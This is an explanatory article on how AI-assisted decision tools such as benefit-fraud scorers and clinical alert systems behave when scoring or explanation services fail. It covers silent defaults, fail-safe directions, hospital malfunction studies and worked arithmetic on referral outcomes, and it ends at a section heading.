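# Fail-safe and silent defaults in AI-assisted decision tools: what should happen when a scoring or explanation service breaks

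## The parts of a decision tool and the vocabulary of failure

An AI-assisted decision tool is software that gives a model's estimate about a case to a reviewer, the person who makes or approves the decision. Banks use such tools for credit applications, welfare agencies for benefit claims, and social services for decisions about care. A typical tool shows a score, such as a probability of fraud, and often an explanation of which facts about the case raised or lowered it.

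A decision tool usually requests scores and explanations over a network from other services, called its dependencies, which sometimes fail. The designers' earlier choices, deliberate or not, determine what the tool does then. A fail-safe design ensures that the tool fails only into states whose harm is acceptable. A silent default is an ordinary-looking value or screen that replaces a missing result without any notice that it has done so. A programmer can write a silent default in one line of code, which may then determine which claimants get checked and which get paid.

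### One case through the tool

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to check requests for Universal Credit advances for signs of fraud. People who have claimed Universal Credit, a state benefit, can ask for an advance if they cannot cover their bills until the first payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the tool from December 2025, describes the process. The Universal Credit system sends the claim data to the model in an API call (a request from one program to another), and the model returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them before DWP pays anything. The legal magazine Counsel reports that claims go to staff when their score is above a threshold.

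DWP withholds the system's architecture, so the table below traces an invented request through a tool of the same type that also has a calibration step and an explanation module. All figures are illustrative.

| Part | What it passes on | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Claim data and records from other databases | Bank account, address, earlier claims |
| Feature step | Numbers and categories computed from those records | Account appears on three other claims; address is five days old |
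| Model | Raw score, the model's direct output | 0.81 |
| Calibration | Calibrated score, adjusted to match observed frequencies | 0.30 |
| Threshold | A route: automatic payment or referral | 0.30 exceeds the limit of 0.25, so the case goes to a reviewer |
| Explanation module | The facts that moved the score, and how far | Average request 0.10; shared account +0.15; new address +0.08; claim history −0.03 |
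| Reviewer's screen | Score, reasons and case file in one view | "30%", three reasons, the claim form |
| Decision | Approve or decline | The reviewer phones the claimant, who shares the account with relatives, and approves |
| Record | What the screen showed, what the reviewer decided, and when | One entry in a log |

Many models produce scores that rank cases well but are poor probabilities. Calibration corrects this by comparing past scores with past outcomes, so that about 30 in 100 requests with a calibrated score of 0.30 turn out to be fraudulent. The step from 0.81 to 0.30 is easy to overlook because raw and calibrated scores both lie between 0 and 1, and a reader cannot tell from the number alone which kind it is.

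DWP's own tool differs from the invented one in what it shows staff. As DWP describes it, the employee receives no risk rating and is not told that the model made the referral, and the department mixes in control cases to guard against bias. The campaign group Foxglove reports, in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, that caseworkers do not see the risk score from another of the department's algorithms either. Hiding the score is reasonable because it keeps reviewers from deferring to it, but it also keeps them from noticing when the score is missing. If the model stopped responding and every request went through unflagged, staff might still receive the control cases, and their only clue would be that fewer cases arrived. The public record does not cover what happens to a request when the model does not respond.

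### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the standard reference for the terms engineers use to describe problems in dependable systems. A fault is the cause of a problem, an error is the part of the system's state that has gone wrong as a result, and a failure is the moment when the service departs from what it should deliver. For example, if someone enters the wrong address for a records database, the wrong address is the fault. The resulting blank field in the claimant's features is the error. The failure occurs when the model returns a score that ignores the claimant's earlier history. Many errors never cause a failure, because the system overwrites the bad value or never needs it.

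The failure of one component then becomes a fault in whatever calls it. In the example, the calibration step can work correctly and still pass on a wrong probability because the raw score it received was wrong. How much this matters depends on what Avižienis and colleagues call dependence, the extent to which one system's dependability is affected by another's. They define trust as accepted dependence, which they say may be accepted unthinkingly. By their definition, building a tool with no provision for a broken scoring service means placing a great deal of trust in that service, whether or not anyone on the project discussed it.

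Their taxonomy also sorts failures by what the user receives. In a content failure, the information is wrong, while in a timing failure, it arrives too early or too late. When both content and timing are wrong, the service either halts or becomes erratic. Silence is a type of halt in which the service produces no output at all. Any of these failures can be signaled, meaning that it comes with a warning, or unsignaled. The warning mechanism can itself fail by raising a false alarm or missing a real loss of function.

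Some failures remove only part of the service and leave the system in a degraded mode. In the taxonomy, the system signals this to its users. A decision tool that can still score but can't explain is in a degraded mode, although plenty of software would not signal it.

### Silent, stopped and still running

Designers cannot prevent every failure, but they can limit how components fail. A component is fail-silent if, to an acceptable extent, it fails only by producing no output. This is desirable in a scoring service because a breakdown then results in no score rather than a wrong one. The output of a fail-passive component sticks at a constant value. A scoring service that returned 0.12 for every new claimant would be fail-passive, and each score would look normal on its own.

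The word "silent" causes confusion because people use it for two nearly opposite things. In dependability theory, it describes a component that produces no output when it breaks, so it doesn't give a wrong answer. In everyday engineering talk, a "fail-silent default" usually means the silent default defined above, where the tool carries on as though nothing had broken and gives a wrong answer.

Fail-stop is a stricter property than fail-silent, at least in its original sense. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, described a processor that halts on any internal failure before the effects become visible. A year later Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, spelled out three conditions:

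- The processor halts instead of making an erroneous change that other processors could see.
- Any other processor can detect that it has halted.
- Part of its storage survives the failure, and the others can read it.

A decision tool most needs its dependencies to meet the second condition, which fail-silence does not include. (Avižienis and colleagues use "fail-stop" more loosely, for any system that fails only by halting.) Schneider also showed how much hardware the full property requires. To withstand *k* failures, his design runs the program on *k* + 1 processors and stores the data on 2*k* + 1, so that a majority of the stored copies stays correct. Withstanding one failure therefore takes two running copies of the program and three copies of the data. If the processors running the program disagree about what to write, the whole group halts. Schneider noted that ordinary processors have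 none of the three properties.

Most callers use a timeout: they wait a fixed time and then treat the service as failed. Schneider warned that this method needs synchronized clocks, since otherwise two machines may disagree about whether a third has halted. The problem is deeper on networks without a firm limit on message delay, where the fail-stop model cannot be implemented at all, according to *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (Sabel and Marzullo, 1994). A timeout therefore establishes little more than that no answer came in time. If a decision tool waits two seconds and hears nothing, the scoring service may have crashed, it may be slow, or it may have answered over a broken link.

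A fail-operational system keeps delivering its service after a part has failed, for instance by switching to a second copy of the model. This is close to what Avižienis and colleagues call fault tolerance, which means avoiding service failures when faults are present. They caution that a system that masks every fault also hides the gradual loss of its spare parts, possibly until none are left, so practical designs combine masking with error detection. A tool that switches to its backup model without alerting anyone has this weakness.

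### How silence becomes a value

The harm usually begins in the caller. In the pseudo-code below, a tool asks for a score and its reasons, and waits two seconds.

```
try:
    score, reasons = ask_model(case, timeout = 2 seconds)
except Timeout:
    score = 0
    reasons = ""
```

Suppose the scoring service is fail-silent and crashes. It sends nothing, as it should. After two seconds the second line raises a timeout, and at that point the system still correctly represents the case as having no score. The fourth line replaces this information with a score of 0, which has the same type as a real score and falls within the same range. The threshold step compares 0 with 0.25 and routes the request to automatic payment, and the log records a claimant with no apparent risk of fraud.

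In the taxonomy's terms, the handler has converted a silent failure of the service into a content failure of the tool, and a detected error into a latent one, meaning an error that is present but that no signal indicates. Every component after the handler works correctly. The programmer may have had a good reason for those two lines, since without them the exception could crash the screen for every reviewer in the office. A caught timeout is only the most obvious of the many ways a broken part can produce a plausible value.

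Changing the fourth line to `score = 1` would send every request to a reviewer instead of paying it. The failure would still be silent, because the reviewer would see a high fraud score on every request and no mention of an outage. Where a default sends a case and whether anyone can see that it is a default are separate design questions. A status flag, which is a field attached to each result, makes defaults visible by marking the result as complete, stale, substituted or missing and giving the reason.

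### Which direction is safe

Engineers call a system fail-open if it lets a case through when a check fails, and fail-closed if it holds the case back. The classic argument for failing closed comes from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) listed "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles. They credit E. Glaser with proposing in 1965 that a system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to grant it.

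Saltzer and Schroeder considered refusal the safer error because people find it and fix it. If a mechanism that grants access only on explicit permission contains a mistake, it will tend to refuse someone who should get in, and that person will soon complain. A mistake in a mechanism that grants access to everyone except those on a list will tend to let the wrong person in, "a failure which may go unnoticed in normal use". Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

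The argument applies only partly to benefit payments. A claimant whose advance does not arrive will notice, but cannot tell an outage from an ordinary fraud check. The claimant also needs the money for bills, and so cannot wait without harm as a user locked out of a file often can.

DWP's figures give some idea of the risks of failing open and of sending every request to staff. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a DWP fairness assessment from July 2025, reports that the department provided 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024 to 2025, or about £570 each. DWP estimated fraud and error at between £0 and £60 million, or at most 7.5% of the value. Those losses occurred with the model and other controls running, and DWP credits the model with helping to more than halve the problem, so a tool that failed open for long would presumably lose more. Requests that the model flagged and an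 employee then approved took a median of one day longer than automatic approvals, but staff saw only a selection of requests during that period. An outage that sent them all to staff, at about 3,800 advances a day, would produce a much longer queue.

Holding every payment protects the payer but may leave a legitimate claimant without rent or food money. Paying every request protects that claimant at the payer's expense. Avižienis and colleagues define a system as fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. A failure is minor when its harm is similar in size to the benefit of correct service. They let each application grade severity, which leaves room for this conflict, but their definition does not specify whose harm counts.

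"Fail-safe" is also ambiguous in security writing. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, gives it two meanings: the system stays secure even if the failure damages something (a synonym for "fail-secure"), or it protects specified data, property or life even if security suffers. Shirey calls these "opposing design alternatives" and tells writers of Internet documents not to use the term without defining it. The same advice suits people who specify benefits or credit tools, because "the tool shall fail safe" is an incomplete requirement unless they add for whom and in which decision. The choice, which may be to hand the case to a person, depends on the harm each error would cause and on the staff available.

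### Losing the explanation and losing the score

The five lines of code above fetch the score and the reasons in one call, so a timeout overwrites both. If the tool calls the explanation module separately, a similar handler around that call can blank the reasons and leave the score in place, which has very different consequences from overwriting both.

In one failure, the explanation module breaks but scoring still works. The request still scores 0.30 and meets the threshold for referral, so a reviewer opens it and sees "30%" above an empty box. The reviewer does not learn that most of the suspicion comes from a shared bank account, and so may never ask the question that would clear the claimant. The reviewer could also misread the empty box, which could mean either that the module is down or that it found nothing worth listing.

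In the other kind of failure, the score itself is lost or wrong. If the tool substitutes 0 for a missing score, the request never reaches the reviewer, so even a careful reviewer can't catch the error. A smaller fault can also produce a wrong score. If only the calibration step fails and the tool passes on the raw score of 0.81, the reviewer reads "81%" for a claimant whose real probability is 30%. The tool also applies the 0.25 threshold, which was chosen for calibrated scores, to raw ones, and may refer far more people than intended. When the score is lost, the explanation is often lost too, because the module has nothing to explain, but losing the explanation doesn't affect the score.

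These breakdowns also require different kinds of evidence. A missing explanation affects the reviewer's judgement, so only studies of people can measure its effect. A substituted score first affects how cases are routed, and anyone who knows the threshold and the usual distribution of scores can calculate much of the damage before reviewers see any cases.

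## How a broken dependency comes to look like a normal result

A decision tool's dependency can crash, respond too late, return only part of an answer, return an old answer, or return a wrong answer in the correct format. A crash or a timeout clearly signals a failure to the caller, so the result can look normal only if the tool's own code discards that signal. Partial and old answers give weaker signals. A wrong answer in the correct format gives no signal, so even well-written code passes it on.

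| Failure | What the caller receives | Code that hides it | What the next step works with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | A refused connection or an error code | A handler that swallows the exception and carries on | Whatever value the variable held before |
| Timeout | Nothing within the time limit | A handler that turns the missing value into zero | A very low score |
| Partial answer | A valid response with some fields empty | A line that fills in the average | An unremarkable case |
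| Stale answer | An old response from a cache | A line that reuses the last value | A score that was once correct |
| Wrong but well-formed answer | A complete response | None, since there is nothing to catch | An ordinary score |

### Crashes and timeouts

A crashed service is the easiest failure to notice. The caller usually gets a refused connection or an error code almost at once, and many programming languages turn this into an exception, which stops the program unless other code catches it. Programmers catch exceptions so that one bad case does not hold up the whole queue. The loop below does this, but with a mistake that is easy to miss.

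```
for case in queue:
    try:
        score = ask_model(case)
    except ServiceError:
        write_log("scoring failed")
    route(case, score)
```

If the call fails for one claimant, the fifth line records the error but assigns nothing to `score`, which still holds the previous claimant's result. The last line then uses that result to route the current claimant. If the service stays down, everyone left in the queue gets the same score. The errors are in the log, but the staff who work through the queue may never see it.

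A fallback method can hide a crash better than a constant default value can, because its output varies from case to case. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a tool that sorts patients' written messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, by medical urgency. An earlier version used a keyword matcher whenever it had no model. On test sentences, the matcher sent most critical cases to the routine queue with a confident message and caught only a small minority. Bayizere gives no exact rates because the script that produced them was never saved with the project. Bayizere has since removed the matcher, and without a model the tool now returns an error with instructions for staff to triage by hand. No patient has used either version.

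Timeouts often lead to a weaker method too. In *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, Pandey (2026) recalls a decision pipeline that had to finish within 100 to 150 milliseconds. When heavy traffic slowed the data services, requests timed out and the pipeline sent them to a simpler model that worked from partial data. Response times stayed within target and the error rate stayed low, but the outputs became more generic and occasionally wrong. The design is not unusual, but the account is an anecdote, since Pandey, an independent researcher, gives no figures from the system.

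Timeouts are also unlikely to be random. A lookup takes longer for a claimant with a long record than for one with none, so a handler that replaces timeouts with 0 may do so mostly for claimants with the longest records.

### Partial and stale answers

A partial answer has the right structure but lacks some of its contents. Many models need a number in every position, so the feature step has to put something in the gaps:

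```
income = record.income or AVERAGE_INCOME
earlier_claims = length(record.claims or [])
```

The first line fills in the average. In a language such as Python, it also overwrites a true income of 0, because `or` treats 0 as missing. The second line turns a failed lookup into an empty list, so the model scores the claimant as someone with no earlier claims. In the invented request from the previous section, most of the suspicion came from a shared bank account. If the account lookup failed and the feature step filled in a typical value, the score would drop below the 0.25 limit.

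A rule of this kind can be perfectly sensible on an ordinary day. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes a hospital model that scores every adult inpatient every 15 minutes for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team replaced missing values for oxygen delivery with "room air", meaning that the patient breathes without extra oxygen. Nurses have little reason to record oxygen for a patient who isn't receiving any, so the guess will usually be right. If the oxygen feed itself broke, the same rule would describe a patient on a ventilator as breathing unaided. (During the study, clinicians did not see the scores.)

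The sepsis model handles its other missing values without substituting invented numbers, but a broken feed can still look like ordinary missing data. A model of this type learns from past records what a missing value usually means, for example that a doctor saw no need for a test. It cannot distinguish such a value from one that is missing because the feed broke.

Gaps in live data are also common enough that an outage may not stand out. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* reports on a Danish tool that uses 84 variables to predict infection or the need for treatment in patients with a form of leukemia. When its developers connected it to a live record system, they found unexpectedly high levels of missing data in key variables. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* describes another live hospital model, whose developers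 carefully matched their training data to the live data but still saw differences once the model was running. Neither team was dealing with an outage, but anyone monitoring such a tool would have to distinguish an outage from these ordinary gaps and differences.

Pandey simulated a gradual loss of data in four stages, using 200 calls to an upstream service. The share of partial responses rose from 4% to 58%, while the accuracy of the resulting decisions fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. An alarm set on accuracy would probably not have gone off. But Pandey generated the data to imitate patterns seen in production, so the small drop looks like an assumption of the simulation rather than a finding. Accuracy fell in a straight line as the share of partial responses rose, which implies that decisions based on partial data were only about 5.6 percentage points less accurate than the others. If those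 decisions had been no better than a coin toss, overall accuracy would have fallen to about 0.66, and most monitors would have caught it. The simulation does illustrate how average accuracy can hide a moderate loss in more than half of cases.

Pandey proposes watching the share of partial responses instead. This works only if the tool can identify partial responses, so every response needs something like a status flag.

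A stale answer usually comes from a cache, a store of recent results that programmers keep to save time:

```
except Timeout:
    score = last_score[claimant]
```

The reused score looks more convincing than a 0 because it belongs to the right person and was correct when the model produced it. How misleading it is depends on what has changed since. The claimant in the example moved five days ago, and the new address raised the fraud score. A score from last week would not include the move, which is the kind of recent change the model is meant to detect.

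In another of Pandey's examples, a service that supplied user profiles began to time out intermittently, and the pipeline fell back on cached or default values, which the eligibility rules treated as complete. Incorrect approvals rose slightly for one group of requests, but the system logs showed no failures. Engineers could see the problem only by comparing the times of the slowdowns with shifts in the decisions.

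### Wrong answers in the correct format

Sometimes the dependency returns a complete but wrong answer, so there is no error for the caller's code to suppress. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) documented a case at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where the record system reminded doctors to consider an antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. The reminder relied on a separate drug classification service to identify antiplatelets.

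After someone rebooted that service's server, a database problem caused the service to return an empty list of antiplatelet drugs. An empty list is a valid response, so the reminder received no error. It applied its rule correctly, found no patients on an antiplatelet drug, and appeared for every patient with coronary artery disease. Over 19 days it appeared 94,343 times, when Wright and colleagues would have expected 24,751.

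Bayizere found a similar fault inside a machine learning model. A language model depends on a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces and gives each piece a number. Bayizere loaded a copy of the triage model from a folder that lacked the tokenizer files. The software loaded a vocabulary of five entries without raising an error, and every word of every message became the same "unknown" symbol.

With no information to distinguish one message from another, the model returned its class prior, roughly the probabilities it would assign to each urgency level without any information about the message. The probabilities were still well formed, the labels were in the right order, and the same message always produced the same result. Bayizere at first mistook this for a familiar problem, a badly trained model that predicts one class for everything. Only a conflict with an earlier record of the same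 model's performance revealed the mistake. The model's output alone could not have shown which explanation was right. Bayizere's test program now checks the vocabulary size and the share of unknown words before accepting any result.

*KinyaMed* shows that this fault can occur with ordinary tools, and anyone with the same software can repeat the test by deleting a few files. It is a single-author preprint about a model that never went into use, so it provides no evidence of how often the fault occurs.

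### Faults in the explanation

An explanation module can give the wrong reasons for a correct score, for example when it uses an older version of the model than the scoring service does. To work out which facts moved a score, the module usually has to run the model many times with different inputs, and a team may give it a separate copy for this purpose. If the team later updates the scoring service but forgets the copy, the reviewer sees the new model's score next to the old model's reasons.

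Simple addition can sometimes expose this. In the invented request, the average score of 0.10 and the three contributions add up to the claimant's 0.30. If the old model would have scored the same claimant at 0.22, its average score and contributions would add up to 0.22 instead of the 0.30 on the screen, and the tool could detect the difference. A reviewer could not detect it if the screen listed reasons without numbers. The check also fails when the two models give the same score but different contributions.

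Bayizere found two related gaps that could let the live service use different settings from those the model was tuned for, without any warning. The service now reads the calibration setting and decision thresholds from the model's folder, and does not start if it cannot apply them exactly.

An attribution method that stops too early causes a different fault. Many explanation modules use Shapley values, which come from game theory. The method adds the facts about a case one at a time, notes how far each one moves the score, and averages the result over every possible order. The order matters when facts reinforce each other. Suppose that a shared account and a new address are each only mildly suspicious but that the combination is much more so. The contributions in the example could then arise as follows:

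| Order | Shared account | New address | Claim history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account before address | +0.08 | +0.15 | −0.03 | +0.20 |
| Address before account | +0.22 | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.20 |
| Average of all orders | +0.15 | +0.08 | −0.03 | +0.20 |

Three facts have only six possible orders, but 20 facts have more than two quintillion, so the software tries a random sample of orders. If a time limit stops it after a single order, the reviewer has an even chance of getting the top row, where the new address looks like the main reason. The reviewer might then ask about the move instead of the account.

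Every row adds up to +0.20, so the addition check passes however early the method stops. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as much computing. A module with a fixed time limit will therefore tend to give worse explanations under heavy load, though they will look just as complete. The addition check can catch an early stop in some other methods. Integrated gradients, for instance, adds up the model's response over many small steps from a baseline case to the real one, and with too few steps the total usually doesn't match the score.

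Wrong reasons can do harm even when nobody questions the decision. Pandey describes a risk-scoring system whose explanations kept naming geography when the real cause was the customer's behavior. Compliance documents repeated the wrong reason, and engineers spent time on the wrong feature. Correlated features caused this error, but the test that exposed it could also apply to errors caused by an outdated version. The test is to change the fact named as the main reason and check whether the score moves, as it should if the explanation is right.

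Pandey demonstrated the test on an artificial model. Removing geography, which the faulty explanation had ranked first, changed the prediction by 0.036, while removing the true main feature changed it by 0.451. Because Pandey built both the model and the faulty ranking, the demonstration shows that the test can work but not how common faulty explanations are.

Some tools use a language model to explain in prose why a case was flagged. The program first fetches the facts of the case, then passes them to the model. If the fetch fails, the program may pass on an empty result and still ask for an explanation. The model can then give reasons that would suit a typical flagged claimant, or it can treat the empty history as a finding and write that the claimant has no earlier claims.

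*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) is relevant to part of this problem. Rahman gave 60 cases based on complaints to a US consumer finance regulator to the language model GLM-5.2, with the evidence intact, compressed, partly removed or made contradictory. The model had to make a decision, audit it and handle any escalation, each time in a fixed format that a program could read. At the decision stage, the format was valid in 30 of 59 outputs with intact evidence, 51 of 60 with compressed evidence and 35 of 60 with evidence partly removed. The difference between the intact and partly removed cases could be due to chance.

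Rahman counted an output as successful only if it was readable and contained the model's own positive judgement of validity. Success fell to zero whenever the evidence was damaged, because no readable output on damaged evidence contained that judgement. All 141 readable audits of damaged cases flagged the damage, although six also carried a mark of false assurance. This suggests that the zero came from the model reporting the damage, not from it writing confidently without facts. A program that checked only the format would have ignored these warnings. Rahman did not test whether the model invents reasons, and the results come from one run of one model with no human marking.

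### Why health checks miss these faults

Operators commonly monitor a service with a health check, a small request that a monitoring program sends every few seconds. If the service replies in time with a success code, the monitor counts it as up. This check detects crashes and often severe slowdowns. It would not have detected the faulty drug classification service, which was replying to requests, or the triage model without its tokenizer.

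*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) named this type of problem, based on experience with Microsoft's Azure cloud. A gray failure is a fault that affects the programs using a system but that the system's own failure detectors do not detect. The paper calls this mismatch differential observability. In one case, a storage server was running out of space, but a bug in how it reported its resources hid this from the program that distributed the work. That program kept sending data to the server, which crashed, restarted, and looked healthy enough to receive more. Eventually the system removed the server, which put more pressure on the others, and the fault spread.

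The idea fits decision tools well because the people who experience a failure are rarely the ones who watch the monitors. Wright and colleagues were surprised to learn that clinicians at their hospital often knew about faulty alerts, while software developers and patient safety leaders mostly did not.

A more demanding check sends a realistic case and examines the answer, but its usefulness depends on what it looks for. Bayizere proposes, but has not built, a check that runs each message through the model twice, once with small changes to capitals and punctuation, and blocks any action if the results differ. Bayizere points out that this would miss the absent tokenizer, since the model would give the same uninformed answer both times. Because a broken part can produce consistent answers, comparing the answer with a known correct one is more reliable.

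Some faults also arise between two healthy services. If one team renames a code in a database and another team's rule still looks for the old one, both services can pass all their own checks.

### How long the faults last

The best evidence on how such faults unfold comes from studies of clinical decision support in hospitals, which is software that shows doctors and nurses alerts and reminders, such as a prompt to order an overdue test. Most of the alerts in these studies follow fixed rules rather than machine learning, but like a scoring model they depend on codes, lists and records that other systems supply. Wright and colleagues investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital, with access to the source code, logs and staff. They estimated the effect of each malfunction by fitting a simple trend to the normal periods and comparing it with the number of alerts that fired.

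| Alert | What went wrong | How long | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule kept the old code | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 missed alerts | By chance, when a researcher demonstrated the alert |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions on sex and smoking, apparently by accident, that no child could meet | 850 days | 176,708 missed alerts | The team graphed the activity of all 201 alerts |
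| Many alerts at once | A software upgrade introduced a programming error | About three days | 859,182 extra alerts | Many users complained immediately |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | The drug classification service failed after a reboot | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users complained almost at once, but finding the cause took weeks |

The same alert can fire several times for one patient, so there are fewer patients than alerts. The paper is also inconsistent about how the last two cases were found. Its methods section cites an examination of alert data, while its results describe complaints from users.

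The two faults that suppressed alerts lasted for years, while the two that produced extra alerts lasted for days or weeks. The extra alerts were often absurd. After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained suggestions for a mammogram and a Pap smear. A missing alert gives users nothing to complain about. The loss of the amiodarone alert was especially hard to notice because it was gradual. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the alert still worked for them, and it was never meant to appear until a patient had taken the drug for a year. Over the whole period, it fired about 71% as often as it should have. A silent default that lowers fraud scores would resemble these missing alerts because it would cause referrals to go missing.

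Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 11 reported four or more a year. When asked how they had found the malfunctions, 24 mentioned user reports, but only six mentioned reviews of how the alerts were performing. None was totally confident that existing procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence.

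The survey went to a professional mailing list, and people who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply, so the result of 27 out of 29 can't be generalized to all hospitals. But the officers could report only the malfunctions they knew about. If users mostly complain about alerts that should not have appeared, the survey will have missed many cases in which an alert failed to appear.

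Later studies found similar faults elsewhere. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) covers five years of data on 226 alerts at a hospital in Oregon. The setting mattered because the Boston hospital had built its own record system, while most US hospitals buy theirs. An expert reviewed graphs of each alert's activity and identified 21 suspicious patterns. Investigation confirmed four as malfunctions and cleared eight, but could not settle the other nine. Neither staff analysts nor users had noticed any of the four malfunctions. Kassakian and colleagues estimate that a site with more than 200 alerts will probably find one or two malfunctions a year.

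Three of the Oregon faults suppressed alerts. One alert depended on a dummy entry for the blood thinner enoxaparin, and it almost stopped firing when routine maintenance put the real drug on the list that doctors searched. Staff forgot to switch a flu vaccination reminder back on for two winters. A third alert was tied to a clinic department that no longer existed in the system. The fourth fault made a reminder for heart patients fire at least twice as often after someone edited it. The hospital's specialists could not explain why, and nobody reported the increase. Users in Boston did complain about extra alerts, but those alerts had risen to more than three times the normal number. Users may therefore notice a large surge but not a doubling.

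*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2017) collected 68 malfunctions from 14 US sites. The most frequent causes were mistakes in building or designing an alert and the introduction of new codes or terms. Sites again learned of the malfunctions mainly from users. False and missing alerts were both common, although a collection that relies on users' reports probably underrepresents missing alerts. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) added nine cases, including both false and missing alerts, that all involved the codes for how a patient takes a drug.

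A newer study from the Mayo Clinic covers more alerts but is weaker as a replication. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, screened about 1,500 alerts over six months for those that staff most often overrode. Many of these worked as intended but were unwelcome. Activity from one alert, about isolation rules for infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the hospital stopped requiring masks for everyone. The technical team found no error in the alert's logic and no change to the software. A sudden change in an alert's activity can thus come from the hospital rather than the software, which may also explain some of the patterns that Kassakian and colleagues could not classify. Because the screening started from alerts that staff had seen and dismissed, it could not have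 found one that had stopped appearing.

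## What a substituted score does to the decisions

A default that lowers fraud scores keeps some cases from being referred to reviewers, while one that raises scores sends reviewers more cases than they can handle. A team can work out both effects with simple arithmetic before anything breaks.

### When a random fifth of the scores fail

Suppose a tool screens 10,000 benefit requests, of which 400 (4%) are fraudulent. When everything works, the tool flags 75% of the fraudulent requests, a share called its recall, and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,600 honest ones. Reviewers therefore receive 780 requests, of which 300 are fraudulent. The tool's precision, the share of flagged requests that are fraudulent, is 38.5%.

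Then the scoring service fails for a random 20% of requests, and the tool gives all 2,000 of them a default score.

| | Normal operation | Default means "low risk" | Default means "high risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests flagged | 780 | 624 | 2,624 |
| Fraudulent and flagged | 300 | 240 | 320 |
| Honest but flagged | 480 | 384 | 2,304 |
| Fraudulent but missed | 100 | 160 | 80 |
| Recall | 75% | 60% | 80% |
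| Precision | 38.5% | 38.5% | 12.2% |

With the low-risk default, the tool misses 60 more frauds than usual, but precision stays at 38.5%. Precision depends only on the flagged requests, and a random failure removes a fifth of both the correct and the wrong flags. A manager whose dashboard tracks precision would see no change in it during the outage.

Recall falls during the outage, but the team can't measure it directly on a live system because it depends on the frauds that the tool missed. The team could investigate a random sample of unflagged requests, but it would need a large one because the fraud rate among them rises only from 1.1% to 1.7%. A sample of 500 would contain about five frauds in normal operation and eight or nine during the outage, and chance could easily produce that difference.

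The number of flags is a better sign. It drops by 156, and chance alone would seldom move it by more than about 55. Real referral numbers vary with the season and policy, so the drop may be less obvious in practice. Daily counts help because a total outage for six days of a 30-day month produces the same monthly totals as a 20% failure all month.

The high-risk default is much harder to overlook because the queue more than triples. Recall is higher than in normal operation, since every fraud among the failed requests goes to a reviewer, but another 1,824 honest claimants come under suspicion.

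That improvement also assumes an office that can get through 2,624 requests. If it can handle only its usual 780 and picks them at random from the queue, it will find about 95 frauds, far fewer than the 240 in the shorter queue that the low-risk default produces. The result is worse still if the screen sorts requests by score and the default is the maximum. Reviewers then spend all their time on unscored requests and find about 31 frauds. A status flag would let them take the 624 properly scored requests first and fill the remaining time with 156 unscored ones, which would yield about 246. (All these figures assume that reviewers recognize every fraud they examine, whatever the screen shows them.)

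Filling in the average score usually has the same effect as using the low default, even though the average lies between the two defaults. A typical request falls below the threshold, so a tool that treats every request it couldn't score as typical will pay them all.

### When long files fail most often

Timeouts, however, will probably mostly affect people with long files. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 requests involve long files and that these requests include half the fraud. The tool works equally well on long and short files, and the service still fails for 2,000 requests in total, but it now fails for 60% of long files and 10% of short ones.

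| | Long files | Short files | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent requests | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Failed scores | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Recall with a low-risk default | 30% | 67.5% | 48.8% |
| Honest claimants flagged with a high-risk default | 62% | 14.5% | 23.4% |

With the low-risk default, the department bears the loss. Overall recall falls to 49% rather than 60%, even though no more scores have failed than before, because the failures are concentrated where the fraud is. Honest claimants with long files benefit slightly, since fewer of them are checked. But many tools flag people, such as patients at risk of infection, to help them. In those tools, the same default withholds help from the people with the longest histories, who may well need it most.

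With the high-risk default, the burden falls on honest claimants instead. Normally, each has a 5% chance of referral. During the outage, the chance rises to 14.5% for those with short files and 62% for those with long ones. Long files are likely to belong to people who have claimed repeatedly or moved often, so an outage can single out a recognizable group even though no one designed the tool to do so.

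This time, precision falls from 38.5% to 33.5% with the low-risk default, because the failures mostly remove flags on long files, and those flags are the most accurate. If long files had contained less fraud than short ones, the same outage would have raised precision, and the dashboard would have shown an improvement.

The damage can also outlast the outage. In normal operation, reviewers find fraud in 7.5% of long files and 1.9% of short ones, a ratio of about four to one. Under the low-risk default, they find it in 3% of long files and 1.7% of short ones. If the team later trains a new model on these records and counts every unreviewed request as honest, the model will learn that long files are less than twice as risky as short ones.

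### When a missing input becomes zero

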